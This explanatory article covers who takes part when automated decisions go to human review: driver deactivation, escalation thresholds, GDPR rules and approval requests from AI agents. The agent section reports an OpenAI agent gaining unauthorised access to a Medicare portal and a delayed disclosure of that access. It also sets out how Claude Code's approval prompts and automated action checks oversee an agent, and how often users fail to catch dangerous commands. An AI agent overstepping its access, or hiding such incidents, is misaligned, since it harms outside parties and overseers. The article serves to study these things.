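# Who takes part when an automated decision is escalated to human review

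## What happens when an automated decision is passed to a person?

An automated decision is an outcome for a person or group that software produces, or largely determines, without a person judging the case first. Organisations increasingly use such decisions to settle questions about individuals, such as whether a benefit claim succeeds or whether a worker can log in. They escalate some of these decisions, which means passing them to a member of staff, for example because the software assigns low confidence to its answer or because somebody appeals. The event or rule that causes an escalation is called the trigger. In the human review that follows, a person examines the individual case and has the power to change its outcome.

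Organisations differ in whom they involve when an automated decision is passed to a person. Some leave the review to their own staff and lawyers. Others inform the decision subject (the person the decision is about), take evidence from them, or deal with a union or lawyer acting for them. The outcome can also affect third parties, such as a complainant or a relative, though the organisation may never contact them.

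### The suspended driver

For example, a ride-hailing passenger reports through the app after an evening trip that the car smelled of alcohol. Software classes the report as a safety matter and suspends the driver's account within minutes. The driver says an earlier passenger spilled a beer.

The case is invented, but Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) does say that a smell of alcohol can count as a sign of impairment, even if riders left it behind. The Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* draws on an advocacy group's survey of 727 American drivers whose access the companies had removed, which the industry calls "deactivation". According to Futurism, those drivers named customer complaints as the leading cause.

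The passenger has a stake as well as the driver, because the passenger either had a frightening ride or has a motive to seek a refund. A fraud analyst at the company checks the complaint, and a company lawyer considers possible lawsuits from both the driver and future passengers. A union may act for the driver. The driver's family depends on the fares. Khafagy (2025) reported in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* that Ousmane Diallo, a New York driver, told a city hearing that he had a wife and three children and had been without his account since 2018. Other drivers also have a stake because they work under the same software and will run into any fault it has.

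### From complaint to correction

Either a company rule that sends safety complaints to an analyst or the driver's own appeal can trigger the escalation here. Which comes first in practice is disputed. Uber states in its slides *Driver access to the platform* (2023) that support agents manually review all consumer reports, while algorithms help to spot suspicious activity at scale. *FareShare* (2025), a paper on a tool for labour organisers, describes drivers suddenly losing access, with notice by pop-up, text message or email, after an automated system or passenger feedback flags them. A driver cannot tell from a pop-up whether a person reviewed the case first. At this stage the company has heard from the passenger, but the driver does not yet know that there is a case.

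Company staff and software alone must then decide whether the outcome waits for the review or takes effect immediately. Waiting exposes the next passenger to risk, but if the driver is suspended immediately, the driver and their family lose income the same day. Uber says the law can require it to put an account on hold while it investigates suspected impairment. When the complaint is about unsafe driving, it may first check whether data from the phone's sensors suggest that the driver drives safely.

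The company then sends the driver a notice explaining what happened, why, and what to do about it. In Colorado, Uber sends it in the app and by email at the time of deactivation. In Washington State, companies must include, among other things, the reason, the internal policy violated, the start date, and a statement that the driver may have a right to appeal with representation from the Driver Resource Center, according to the Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a paper on gig work in India, proposes a fuller notice. Its mock-up of a suspension screen shows the rule broken, the appeal deadline, the agent handling the appeal, and the date by which she will decide. The paper also recommends putting timestamped evidence on the same screen as the appeal button, with sensitive details blurred.

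Drivers report getting much less information in their notices. In the survey of 727 drivers, 85% had no warning and 15% received no reason, according to Futurism. In an earlier Californian survey, *Fired by an App* (2023), 30% of deactivated drivers received no explanation. Advocacy groups and drivers' organisations backed both surveys, so the percentages may not hold for all drivers. The lack of a warning is also less damning than the lack of a reason, because Uber openly reserves the right to act without warning for legal or safety reasons. New York City passed a law against deactivation without notice, but Uber and Lyft had blocked it by July 2026, according to *Ride-hailing platforms block NYC's new driver deactivation protections* (Stephens, 2026).

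Both sides provide evidence, but rarely at the same time. The company already holds the complaint and the sensor data, and Uber says it tries to identify riders who make false allegations to get refunds. The Colorado driver has 30 days to appeal and can then add a written account, dashcam video, audio recordings or a police report. This is a hearing in the broad sense of any chance to give the reviewer facts and arguments before the outcome is final. *Fired By App* (2023), by the drivers' organisation Rideshare Drivers United, claims that most drivers never get such a hearing. In the example, a breath test could have settled the question that evening but is worthless two days later. The driver and passenger do not meet, and other drivers who might recognise the pattern do not know about the case.

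The review usually takes place inside the company. Lyft told Khafagy that a different member of its safety team looks at the evidence and decides. Some New York drivers who have not been accused of crimes such as theft or assault can go to a panel that Uber runs and developed with the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds. In other cases, the driver does not attend and the reviewer works from a file.

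In Colorado, Uber promises a final answer within 14 days, barring circumstances outside its control. It also promises specific reasons unless giving them would put other users at risk. That exception can protect passengers, but it can also leave drivers unsure why they were locked out. It is hard to establish how often drivers win. Of 154 New York drivers who told the New York Taxi Workers Alliance that they had appealed to Uber, 95% were still locked out; Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* gives 98% for the 86 who appealed to Lyft. The Guild responds that it got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in a year, 90% of the cases it opened. Both companies reject the survey. Drivers who got their accounts back had less reason to fill it in, and the Guild counts only its own cases, so neither side's figure is the overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the review changes.

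If the driver wins, they at least get a working account back. Two weeks of lost fares are a separate matter, and *FareShare* describes a tool that labour organisers use to estimate such losses. The driver's family is affected most at this stage but takes no part in it.

The last stage is correcting the system. Suppose the software treats every mention of beer as a sign of a drunk driver. Reinstating one driver does not fix the fault for the others, so someone has to report the analyst's finding to the engineers. By then, the driver who exposed the fault and the union are normally no longer involved.

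### Reviewing a case and overseeing a system

The analyst who reads the driver's file carries out human review. Human oversight means monitoring a system's operation with the power to intervene. The engineer does this by watching how often the software suspends people, and can change its thresholds or switch it off. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) adds a test for both roles, which is whether the decision could have come about without the person. A person is constitutive of a decision process if it cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and corrective if it produces decisions by default but they can step in to prevent, modify or override one. The paper compares the constitutive person to a gate and the corrective person to a switch.

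A small design choice can turn a gate into a switch, or a switch into a gate. The analyst is a gate if no suspension takes effect until they click "approve", even if they do so mechanically. They are a switch if every suspension takes effect after an hour unless they veto it. When nobody gets to the queue on a busy night, cases build up under the first arrangement, while under the second, drivers are suspended without review.

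The reviewer's role is harder to classify in appeals because it depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. The software suspended our driver on its own, so the appeal reviewer was not part of that process. But the appeal cannot end without the reviewer's ruling, so the reviewer is a gate in the appeal. A favourable ruling restores the account but comes too late to prevent the suspension. Baum and Laux also distinguish intervention before an outcome takes effect from periodic checks afterwards, such as weekly audits, which can affect only later decisions.

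Baum and Laux use the term "human overseer" only for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor and intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk. By that definition, an analyst who approves everything takes part in every decision but is not an overseer. An analyst who must also watch for faults in the software is checking a process they are part of, so Baum and Laux recommend an independent overseer at another level of the organisation.

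Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe such levels in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, systemic oversight retrains or redesigns the system, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. At the ride-hailing company, these would fall roughly to the analyst, the engineers and the lawyer. Escalation can also run between levels. An analyst who keeps seeing the beer error cannot retrain the software but can flag the error to those who can. When the group applied its framework to a hiring system, it found a risk that responsibility would shift between two designated overseers. The framework treats people affected by the system as part of the task being overseen. These people have no oversight role of their own, but their reports can inform an overseer, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

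### What makes a reviewer more than a formality

European data protection authorities have given this point the most practical attention. The 2018 version of the EU guidelines on automated decisions warns companies against fabricating human involvement and asks for more than "just a token gesture". The Spanish authority (AEPD) turns that into a checklist in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, examines assumptions that failed in practice. It defines oversight broadly enough to include evaluating individual decisions, so its lessons apply to case reviewers too.

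The reviewer first needs the authority to change the decision. In the AEPD's example, a prison officer who must carry out a parole decision cannot change it or the risk prediction behind it. A support agent who can only forward the driver's appeal also lacks this authority. The EDPS cites the algorithm that the British exams regulator Ofqual used in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

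The reviewer also needs competence, which means knowing both the subject and the system's limits. The EDPS recommends training staff on real examples of the system's failures. The reviewer needs information too, and the AEPD lists the person's data, how the organisation collected it, the context the system ignored, and anything else the reviewer considers relevant. In the driver's case, the ignored context is the earlier passenger with the beer, and an analyst who sees only a complaint and a risk score has no basis for disagreeing with the system.

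The AEPD calculates that a reviewer who had to check 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, would have to read about 21 pages a minute. The review must happen while it can still do some good, ideally before the outcome reaches the person affected.

Independence is harder to inspect. The EDPS reports that Polish job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they were overworked, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, targets rewarded staff for the number of notices, and many employees passed them on without proper review. The EDPS, following work by Sterz and colleagues, therefore adds "fitting intentions" to the requirements, meaning that the reviewer must be trying to prevent harm. A second reader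 helps with some of this, especially one who judges the case without knowing the first reader's conclusion. At the ride-hailing company, though, both readers would probably answer to the same managers.

Outsiders cannot tell from the results alone whether reviewers are using their own judgement. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. The EDPS observes that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers were using their own judgement. Experiments have shown that even well-placed reviewers miss errors.

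### Six degrees of participation

Those conditions all concern the reviewer. Everyone else can take part in the following ways:

- Being told: the driver receives notice of the suspension, the reason and the next step.
- Giving evidence: the driver sends the reviewer facts, such as dashcam video from that evening.
- Contesting: the driver argues that the decision was wrong and asks the company to change it, for instance because a smell in the car does not prove that anyone drove drunk.
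- Being represented: a union official or lawyer does these things on the driver's behalf.
- Sharing the decision: somebody from outside the company has a vote on the outcome, for example a driver on a review panel.
- Shaping the rules: drivers or their union help to settle, before any case arises, which complaints justify a suspension.

A person can have a later item on this list without the earlier ones. For example, a union might negotiate the rules and never hear of this suspension. The EDPS wants workers' representatives and affected communities to have "a seat at the table" when organisations design and deploy such systems. That would let them shape the rules, but it would not give individual drivers a hearing.

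The table applies the list to the example, assuming the company has a policy like Uber's in Colorado and no union agreement. "No" means the procedure gives the person no such part, and a dash means the question does not arise.

| | Told | Gives evidence | Contests | Represented | Shares the decision | Shapes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Yes, with limits on reasons | Yes, on appeal | Yes, within 30 days | If the driver finds someone | No | No |
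| Passenger | No | Yes, in the complaint | No | No | No | No |
| Fraud analyst | Yes | Collects it | – | – | Makes it | By reporting faults |
| Company lawyer | In serious cases | – | – | Acts for the company | Advises | Yes |
| Union | Only by the driver | Through the driver | Through the driver | Acts for the driver | No | No |
| Family | Only by the driver | No | No | No | No | No |
| Other drivers | No | No | No | No | No | No |

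The passenger's row is unusual because the passenger's complaint starts the process, but the passenger has no further part in it unless the analyst asks a question. This is true even if the company restores the account of someone the passenger believes was drunk.

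## Who decides which cases reach a person?

A driver can put evidence before a reviewer only if the case reaches one. Few organisations have the staff to read every case their software handles, so they send some to a person and leave the rest to the software. How they choose can matter more to the driver than anything that happens in the review.

### Three kinds of trigger

Engineers build some triggers into the software. Most classifiers produce a score with their answer, such as a 70% probability that a complaint is true, and engineers can set a confidence threshold so that cases with middling scores go to a person. They can also write a rule that ignores the score, such as one that sends every allegation of assault to an analyst, or a rule that counts events. For example, Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer, has an automated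 check that blocks risky actions. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Staff can also escalate a case because something about it bothers them. An analyst might notice that all the complaints about one driver's car came on Friday nights, just after trips from the same bar. An engineer is unlikely to have written a rule for that pattern. But analysts can only escalate cases they see, and they need managers who accept the delay this causes.

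Finally, an outsider can start a review. A driver may appeal, a passenger may complain, or a union may take up a batch of cases. The law gives some people a right to request a review, but that right is of little use to someone who does not know that software made the decision. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme, asked for "a clear path for those affected by decisions to seek review". iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that she also wanted departments to disclose on their websites that they use automated decisions, explain the process in plain language, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts.

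These triggers catch different mistakes. A confidence threshold catches cases where the software's confidence is low, so it misses every case where the software is wrong with high confidence. Suppose that past complaints mentioning alcohol nearly always ended in deactivation. Software trained on those complaints may give our driver a 98% probability of misconduct, even if spilled beer explains the complaint. At that score, the threshold doesn't send the case to an analyst, so the driver can reach a person only by appealing.

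Appeals also miss some errors, because nobody appeals a decision in their own favour. If the software wrongly clears a drunk driver, the driver will keep quiet, and the passenger who might object never learns the result. A company that relies on drivers' appeals will therefore correct only wrongful suspensions. Even suspended drivers appeal only if they read the notice in time, write well enough to argue and think it worth the trouble.

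Whoever sets the trigger therefore decides who gets a review. A company can halve its review queue by editing one number in the software's settings, without changing its appeals policy or telling anyone. Drivers who lose a review this way never find out that they would have had one.

### Where the threshold should lie

A standard way to decide which cases a person should review goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow. In papers from 1957 and 1970, he studied when a machine that reads printed characters should leave a character unidentified instead of guessing.

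Let p be the probability that the driver committed the misconduct. The company can clear the driver, suspend the driver, or send the case to a reviewer. Clearing does harm only if the driver is guilty, so its expected cost is p × (cost of wrongly clearing). Suspending does harm only if the driver is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × (cost of wrongly suspending). Software acting alone should choose the cheaper of the two. If the reviewer is always right, a review costs only the reviewer's time. The company should therefore escalate when

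min[ p × (cost of wrongly clearing), (1 − p) × (cost of wrongly suspending) ] > cost of review.

Suppose each error causes a loss of 100 units and each review a loss of 10. The expected loss from clearing a case is 100p, which exceeds the loss from a review when p is above 0.10. The expected loss from suspending is 100(1 − p), which exceeds the loss from a review when p is below 0.90. Cases with p between 0.10 and 0.90 therefore go to a person, and the software decides the rest.

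A wrongful suspension takes away the driver's income and perhaps the car bought on credit. If the driver's loss is counted at 400, the lower limit stays at 0.10, but the upper limit rises to 0.975, where 400(1 − p) falls to 10. A driver with a score of 0.95 now gets a reviewer, but would have lost the account without review on the same evidence under the first set of costs.

The costs also suggest what should happen while a case waits in the queue. With equal costs, suspending the driver has a lower expected cost than clearing them once p exceeds 0.5. With the driver's loss at 400, the threshold rises to 0.8, so a driver at p = 0.6 should keep working until someone has read the file. This is only a rough guide, because a few days' wait harms both sides less than a final error.

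All this assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about nine in ten drivers who score 0.9 did what the passenger alleged. A company cannot check this from the cases it escalates, because those all lie inside the band. It has to send a person some randomly chosen cases from outside the band.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers make errors, which add to the cost of a review. Suppose the reviewer gets one case in five wrong, whether the driver is guilty or innocent. If either kind of error costs 100, the expected cost of a review is 30, with 10 for the reviewer's time and 20 for mistakes. The band of cases worth escalating shrinks to those between 0.30 and 0.70. If the reviewer gets two cases in five wrong, a review costs 50. No case is then worth escalating, because the expected cost of the software's guess is 50 even in the most uncertain case.

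When the driver's loss counts for 400, review is the best choice only when p is between about 0.56 and 0.91. This range is narrower than before because a careless reviewer will cause some innocent drivers to lose accounts that the software would have left alone. At p = 0.5, the expected loss is 50 if the driver is cleared and 60 if the case goes to this reviewer.

| Cost of wrongly clearing | Cost of wrongly suspending | Reviewer's error rate | Cases to escalate |
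|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0% | p from 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 400 | 0% | p from 0.10 to 0.975 |
| 100 | 100 | 20% | p from 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 100 | 400 | 20% | p from 0.56 to 0.91 |

The calculation favors human review by treating the reviewer's error rate as fixed. A wider band sends more files to the same staff, who have less time for each and make more mistakes. The value of review also depends on whether the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's. If an analyst looks at the score and always agrees with it, the company pays 10 units for a review that corrects none of the software's errors.

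These figures are at least as good a case for better reviewers as for fewer reviews. In the equal-cost example, cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% widens the band from 0.30–0.70 to 0.20–0.80. Hearing from the driver might help reduce errors.

### Who should set the costs?

The formula doesn't set the 100 or the 400. In practice, engineers, managers and lawyers at the company set the costs when they choose the threshold, often without writing them down.

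The company has an obvious reason to put a low value on the driver's loss. If it can give the trip to another driver, a wrongful suspension may cost it very little. If that cost is 8 units, less than the cost of a review, the company would think it sensible never to check a suspension, however doubtful the evidence. Software acting on those costs would suspend anyone with a score above about 0.07.

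Still, there is a case for letting the company set the costs. It knows what reviews cost and how often complaints prove true, and it may have to answer in court if a driver it cleared hurts somebody. But drivers know far better what two weeks without fares does to a household, and future passengers face most of the physical risk. Neither group would be impartial if it set the costs alone, since drivers would tend to play down the danger of a wrongful clearance and passengers the harm of a wrongful suspension. This is a reason to find some way of combining their views.

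Min Kyung Lee and colleagues built such a method in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that feed people. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation. A nearby one is easier to serve, but one further away may need the food more. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built a model of their own priorities. They could choose between pairs of imaginary cases and have software learn from their choices, or write scoring rules themselves. For every new donation, each person's model ranked the possible recipients, and a voting procedure combined the rankings by awarding points for each position.

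Participants felt that the models represented their views, and the paper reports that donations were spread more fairly and that people thought the process was fairer. The exercise also exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been making decisions. But the trial was small, and its participants shared the goal of getting food delivered, in a way that suspended drivers and frightened passengers do not share a goal. Participants also had to decide how much each group's vote counted, and they gave the most weight to the charity's own staff. Drivers might be less willing to give a ride-hailing company the most weight.

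This precedent is useful mainly because it gave affected people a say over the rule and took up their time only once. A similar group could decide how heavily to weigh a wrongful suspension, and the company could then calculate the band. Few projects have given people that much say. Delgado and colleagues surveyed participatory AI projects in 2023 and found that most consulted people on parts of a design and seldom gave them any power to decide.

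### Training a model to hand over cases

Unlike a confidence threshold, which depends only on the software, learning to defer also takes the reviewer into account. Engineers train a model on past cases for which they have both the true answer and a person's decision. During training, the model incurs a penalty for its own errors on the cases it keeps and for the person's errors on the cases it hands over, sometimes with a further penalty for taking up the person's time. It learns to hand over the cases in which the person is likely to do better.

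The two methods can differ on cases that both the software and the reviewer judge poorly. For example, nobody can tell two days after the trip whether our driver had been drinking. A threshold would send the case to an analyst because the score is uncertain, but a model that has learned to defer might decide it itself, since analysts have done no better than chance on such cases.

That is efficient in theory, but it can work against participation because the model learns how well analysts did with the information they had at the time. If they worked from the passenger's complaint alone, their record is a poor guide to how well they would do after hearing from the driver, and the model may not send them cases that such a hearing could have settled. Training the model also requires the correct decision for each past case, which companies rarely have for suspensions. If they use the analysts'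 rulings instead, the analysts will appear never to have made a mistake.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, ask the narrower question of which parts of a case a person should look at, assuming that someone will look at it. They tested a selection rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supported the claims. The rule then chose a few aspects for human judgement, and a statistical model combined all the scores to predict the average mark from the paper's reviewers.

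The rule multiplies how much of the human judgement on an aspect the AI's scores fail to predict by how strongly that unpredicted part affects the final mark. A person can add little when an AI marks every paper too generously but ranks them as people would, because a simple correction removes the generosity. A person can add much more when the AI gives nearly every paper the same score for originality. In the driver's case, the software may read braking data about as well as an analyst does but be useless at telling whose beer it was, so the analyst should spend the time on that question.

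Predictions that used human judgements on three of the ten aspects came about as close to the reviewers' average mark as predictions that used human judgements on all ten. For one of the three language models, the average error on a ten-point scale was 0.475 points with three aspects, 0.481 with all ten, and about 0.70 with the AI's scores alone. Predictions were worse when the aspects for people to judge were chosen at random, or when they were the ones where the rule expected the AI and the human to disagree most. On its own, the same language model recommended accepting 2,166 of 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. The team deliberately chose cheap models, so that last figure is weak evidence of how the strongest current models would perform.

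The paper acknowledges that no reviewer took part in the experiment. Instead, a language model extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, which came with the marks that the system was trying to predict. When Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's text to predict the other reviewers' marks, two aspects still closed 86% to 94% of the gap between the AI's scores alone and the full set of AI and human judgements. This is encouraging, but it measures how well the system reproduces past decisions, and nobody has shown that the system improves decisions or saves anyone time.

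The rule also chose the same three aspects for every paper, which were evidence, originality and significance, and a committee could have written that list without any mathematics. It never chose ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, so the human scores hardly varied and the rule could not learn from them. The paper proposes letting the body that runs the process protect some questions, so that a person always considers them. Protecting ethics added one question per paper and hardly changed the accuracy. A ride-hailing company could protect the question "has the driver been heard?" in the same way. Here again somebody must decide what to protect, and the paper leaves that to the conference.

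### People whom a threshold serves worse

Escalating uncertain cases may not protect every group equally. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested a closely related practice, letting image and text classifiers decline to answer when their confidence was low. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose, but across five datasets the gap between groups often grew. For some groups, accuracy on the cases the classifier still answered fell as it declined more of them.

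This happens when a classifier relies on a shortcut that works for most people. For example, one that has learned to associate blond hair with women can misclassify blond men with high confidence. These errors fall outside the uncertainty band, so the extra review goes to other people.

Drivers who work near bars at night could be in the same position. Suppose the software gives two groups of drivers a score of 0.93. In one group 93% are guilty, but among the night drivers only 75% are, because their passengers often spill drinks. If either kind of error has a cost of 100, suspending a night driver without review has an expected cost of 25, compared with 10 for a review. The software calculates the expected cost of suspension as 7, so it does not escalate the case. These numbers are invented, and the 2021 tests did not involve workers or suspensions, so how often this happens on real platforms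 is unknown.

Tan and colleagues warn of a similar danger in their own method, though they did not measure it. If the AI is biased about language, writing style or an institution's resources, the rule may send less human attention to some people's work. They recommend giving a random share of cases a full human review and checking error rates for each group. Appeals also help because they do not depend on the score, but only if the people who received confident but wrong scores can appeal.

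### Pupils who could not appeal

In 2020, the government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. The Ofqual algorithm that lowered many A-level grades used each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of their pupils.

A fixed rule determined where human judgement counted. If a school had five or fewer pupils in a subject, the teachers' grades stood because there was too little data for reliable statistics. In somewhat larger groups, the teachers' grades counted in part. The rule had a sound statistical reason, but small classes are more common in private schools, so pupils there benefited more from their teachers' opinions.

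Appeals did not make up for this, because pupils could not appeal themselves and had to persuade their school to do it. The grounds were narrow, such as wrong data or evidence that the school's past results were a poor guide to this year's group. Pupils could not appeal against their place in the teachers' ranking. Going through schools made some sense because there were hundreds of thousands of grades and the school held the records an appeal would need. But the school had also drawn up the ranking, so a pupil who thought it unfair had to ask for help from the people responsible for it.

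Results came out on 13 August. Two days later Ofqual published guidance on appeals based on mock exams and withdrew it within hours. Pupils protested together, and in response Ofqual replaced the calculated grades with teachers' grades wherever those were higher. It did this on 17 August, when universities were already filling places.

### Approval requests from AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as running commands or filling in forms, as well as answering questions. A request for approval before the agent acts usually triggers human review. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes checkpoints at which the work pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or other input. A written specification for the application lists these checkpoints, so whoever writes the specification decides when a person gets involved.

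The request for review normally goes to the user, or to the business that operates the agent. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, Claude Code originally asked its users before it ran commands or changed files. Other people do not get a request, even if the agent is about to write to them or use their website. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advises keeping a person to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where other users or third-party services may be involved, but that person is still on the user's side of the transaction.

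Asking every outsider would be unworkable, and most actions do them no harm. The user is also the person who can stop the agent. Outsiders therefore depend on how carefully the user reads each request, and the current figures on that are poor. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests for permission. Many of those requests were surely harmless, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

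Under the threshold rule, if a reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, a request is worth sending only when the expected harm is more than seven times the level that would justify asking a perfect reviewer. The error rate also can't be treated as fixed. As the fall from 17% to 5% shows, each additional request makes later ones less useful.

Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its product. An automated check now reviews most actions in place of the user, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer at work, so the experiment may understate how careful real users are. Among real sessions that the company's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check involved serious harm that the user had not asked for. But users choose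 their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Users were much more critical when Claude Code showed them a whole plan, and rejected 39% of those plans. They may have had reasons unrelated to safety, but the rejection rate suggests that people think harder about a few substantial questions than about many small ones. The automated check is a step toward asking fewer, more substantial questions. It also looks for actions aimed outside the user's own environment, which gives outsiders some protection. However, Anthropic decides what the check should block, and the agent asks the user when it needs an answer.

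In Australia, the outsider was a government agency, which was not told of an incident for almost three months. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). It told the government thirty days later, on 10 September, in an email to an address for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, shows that staff first dealt with the email the following afternoon and that the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had since learned to tell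 people sooner, even with partial information. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, so the delay may have done little damage. But Kwon also agreed that without the email the agency might never have discovered the access, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and so it might never have been able to complain. The government has since accepted a recommendation to make AI companies report such incidents immediately, but until it legislates, the companies decide whether to disclose them, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* notes.

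## Whom does the law require to be told and heard?

Where no law requires disclosure, a company can choose whom to tell about an automated decision. The European Union limited that choice in May 2018, when its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. The GDPR governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, and its Article 22 covers decisions that software makes about them.

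### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition rather than a right a person has to claim, so a company can break the law even if nobody objects.

The law covers the driver suspended over a smell of alcohol only if three conditions are met. There must be a decision, and a suspension is one. Its effect must be serious, and losing access to one's income is more serious than, for example, a reminder to air out the car. The decision must also rest solely on automated processing, which is the condition most disputes are about.

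Article 22 does not apply if an analyst reads the complaint first and can refuse to suspend the driver. It probably does apply if the analyst approves whatever the software proposes, because token involvement does not count under the EU guidelines. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber in April 2023. A group of drivers argued that software had dismissed them for alleged fraud, and Uber replied that its staff had checked the cases. The court ruled that Uber had not shown these checks to be much more than symbolic, although a lower court had accepted Uber's account two years earlier.

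A company may let software decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A platform would probably rely on its contract with the driver, but regulators read "necessary" strictly and ask whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Consent is a weak basis too, since a driver who must click "agree" to keep working has little choice. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health.

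A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), an article by the British law firm Mills & Reeve, points out that only these two of the three exceptions explicitly require a chance to contest the decision with a human. Under the third, the law authorising the decision must contain suitable safeguards.

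The driver can therefore ask for a human reviewer and tell that person about the spilled beer. This hearing is limited because it comes after the decision, can take place entirely in writing, and may be conducted by someone who works for the company that suspended the driver. Article 22 does not require the company to restore the account in the meantime.

The right to be heard under Article 22 applies only to decisions that software makes alone. If an analyst reads the complaint carefully and suspends the driver without contacting them, the driver has no right under that article to state their view. A company can therefore comply by adding a reviewer who never hears from the driver. The driver could still request a copy of their data and have errors corrected under other articles of the GDPR, and employment law may give them further rights.

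When a company collects someone's data, the GDPR's separate notice rules require it to disclose that it makes such decisions, explain their logic in a meaningful way and describe their likely consequences. People can also request this information later, and the company normally has one month to answer, or three in complex cases. These rules do not expressly require the company to tell someone at the moment its software suspends their account. People may also be unaware of their rights. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

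### When a score is already a decision

Companies often buy a score from another firm and leave the final decision to their own staff. The Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA answered only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

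The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant would be left without an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe one because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

If the ride-hailing company bought its fraud scores from a supplier and its analysts nearly always followed them, the same reasoning could give the supplier duties to a driver as well. But the Court did not say how often a company must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it, and an analyst who also reads the complaint and looks at the sensor data might rely on the score much less.

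In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she wanted to know why. The Court ruled that the credit firm had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula would not meet that requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

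In the driver's case, a useful explanation might be that the word "alcohol" in the complaint led to the suspension, and that the account would have stayed open without that word. The driver could then reply with the story about the beer. The Court itself linked explanation to the ability to reply, since people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company raising this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and settles the objection. The same applies where an explanation would reveal other people's data. The passenger's complaint is partly information about the passenger, so the passenger's privacy can limit what the driver sees, but this does not mean that anyone has to ask the passenger.

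National courts have since applied these rules to everyday businesses. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

### The fine against Uber

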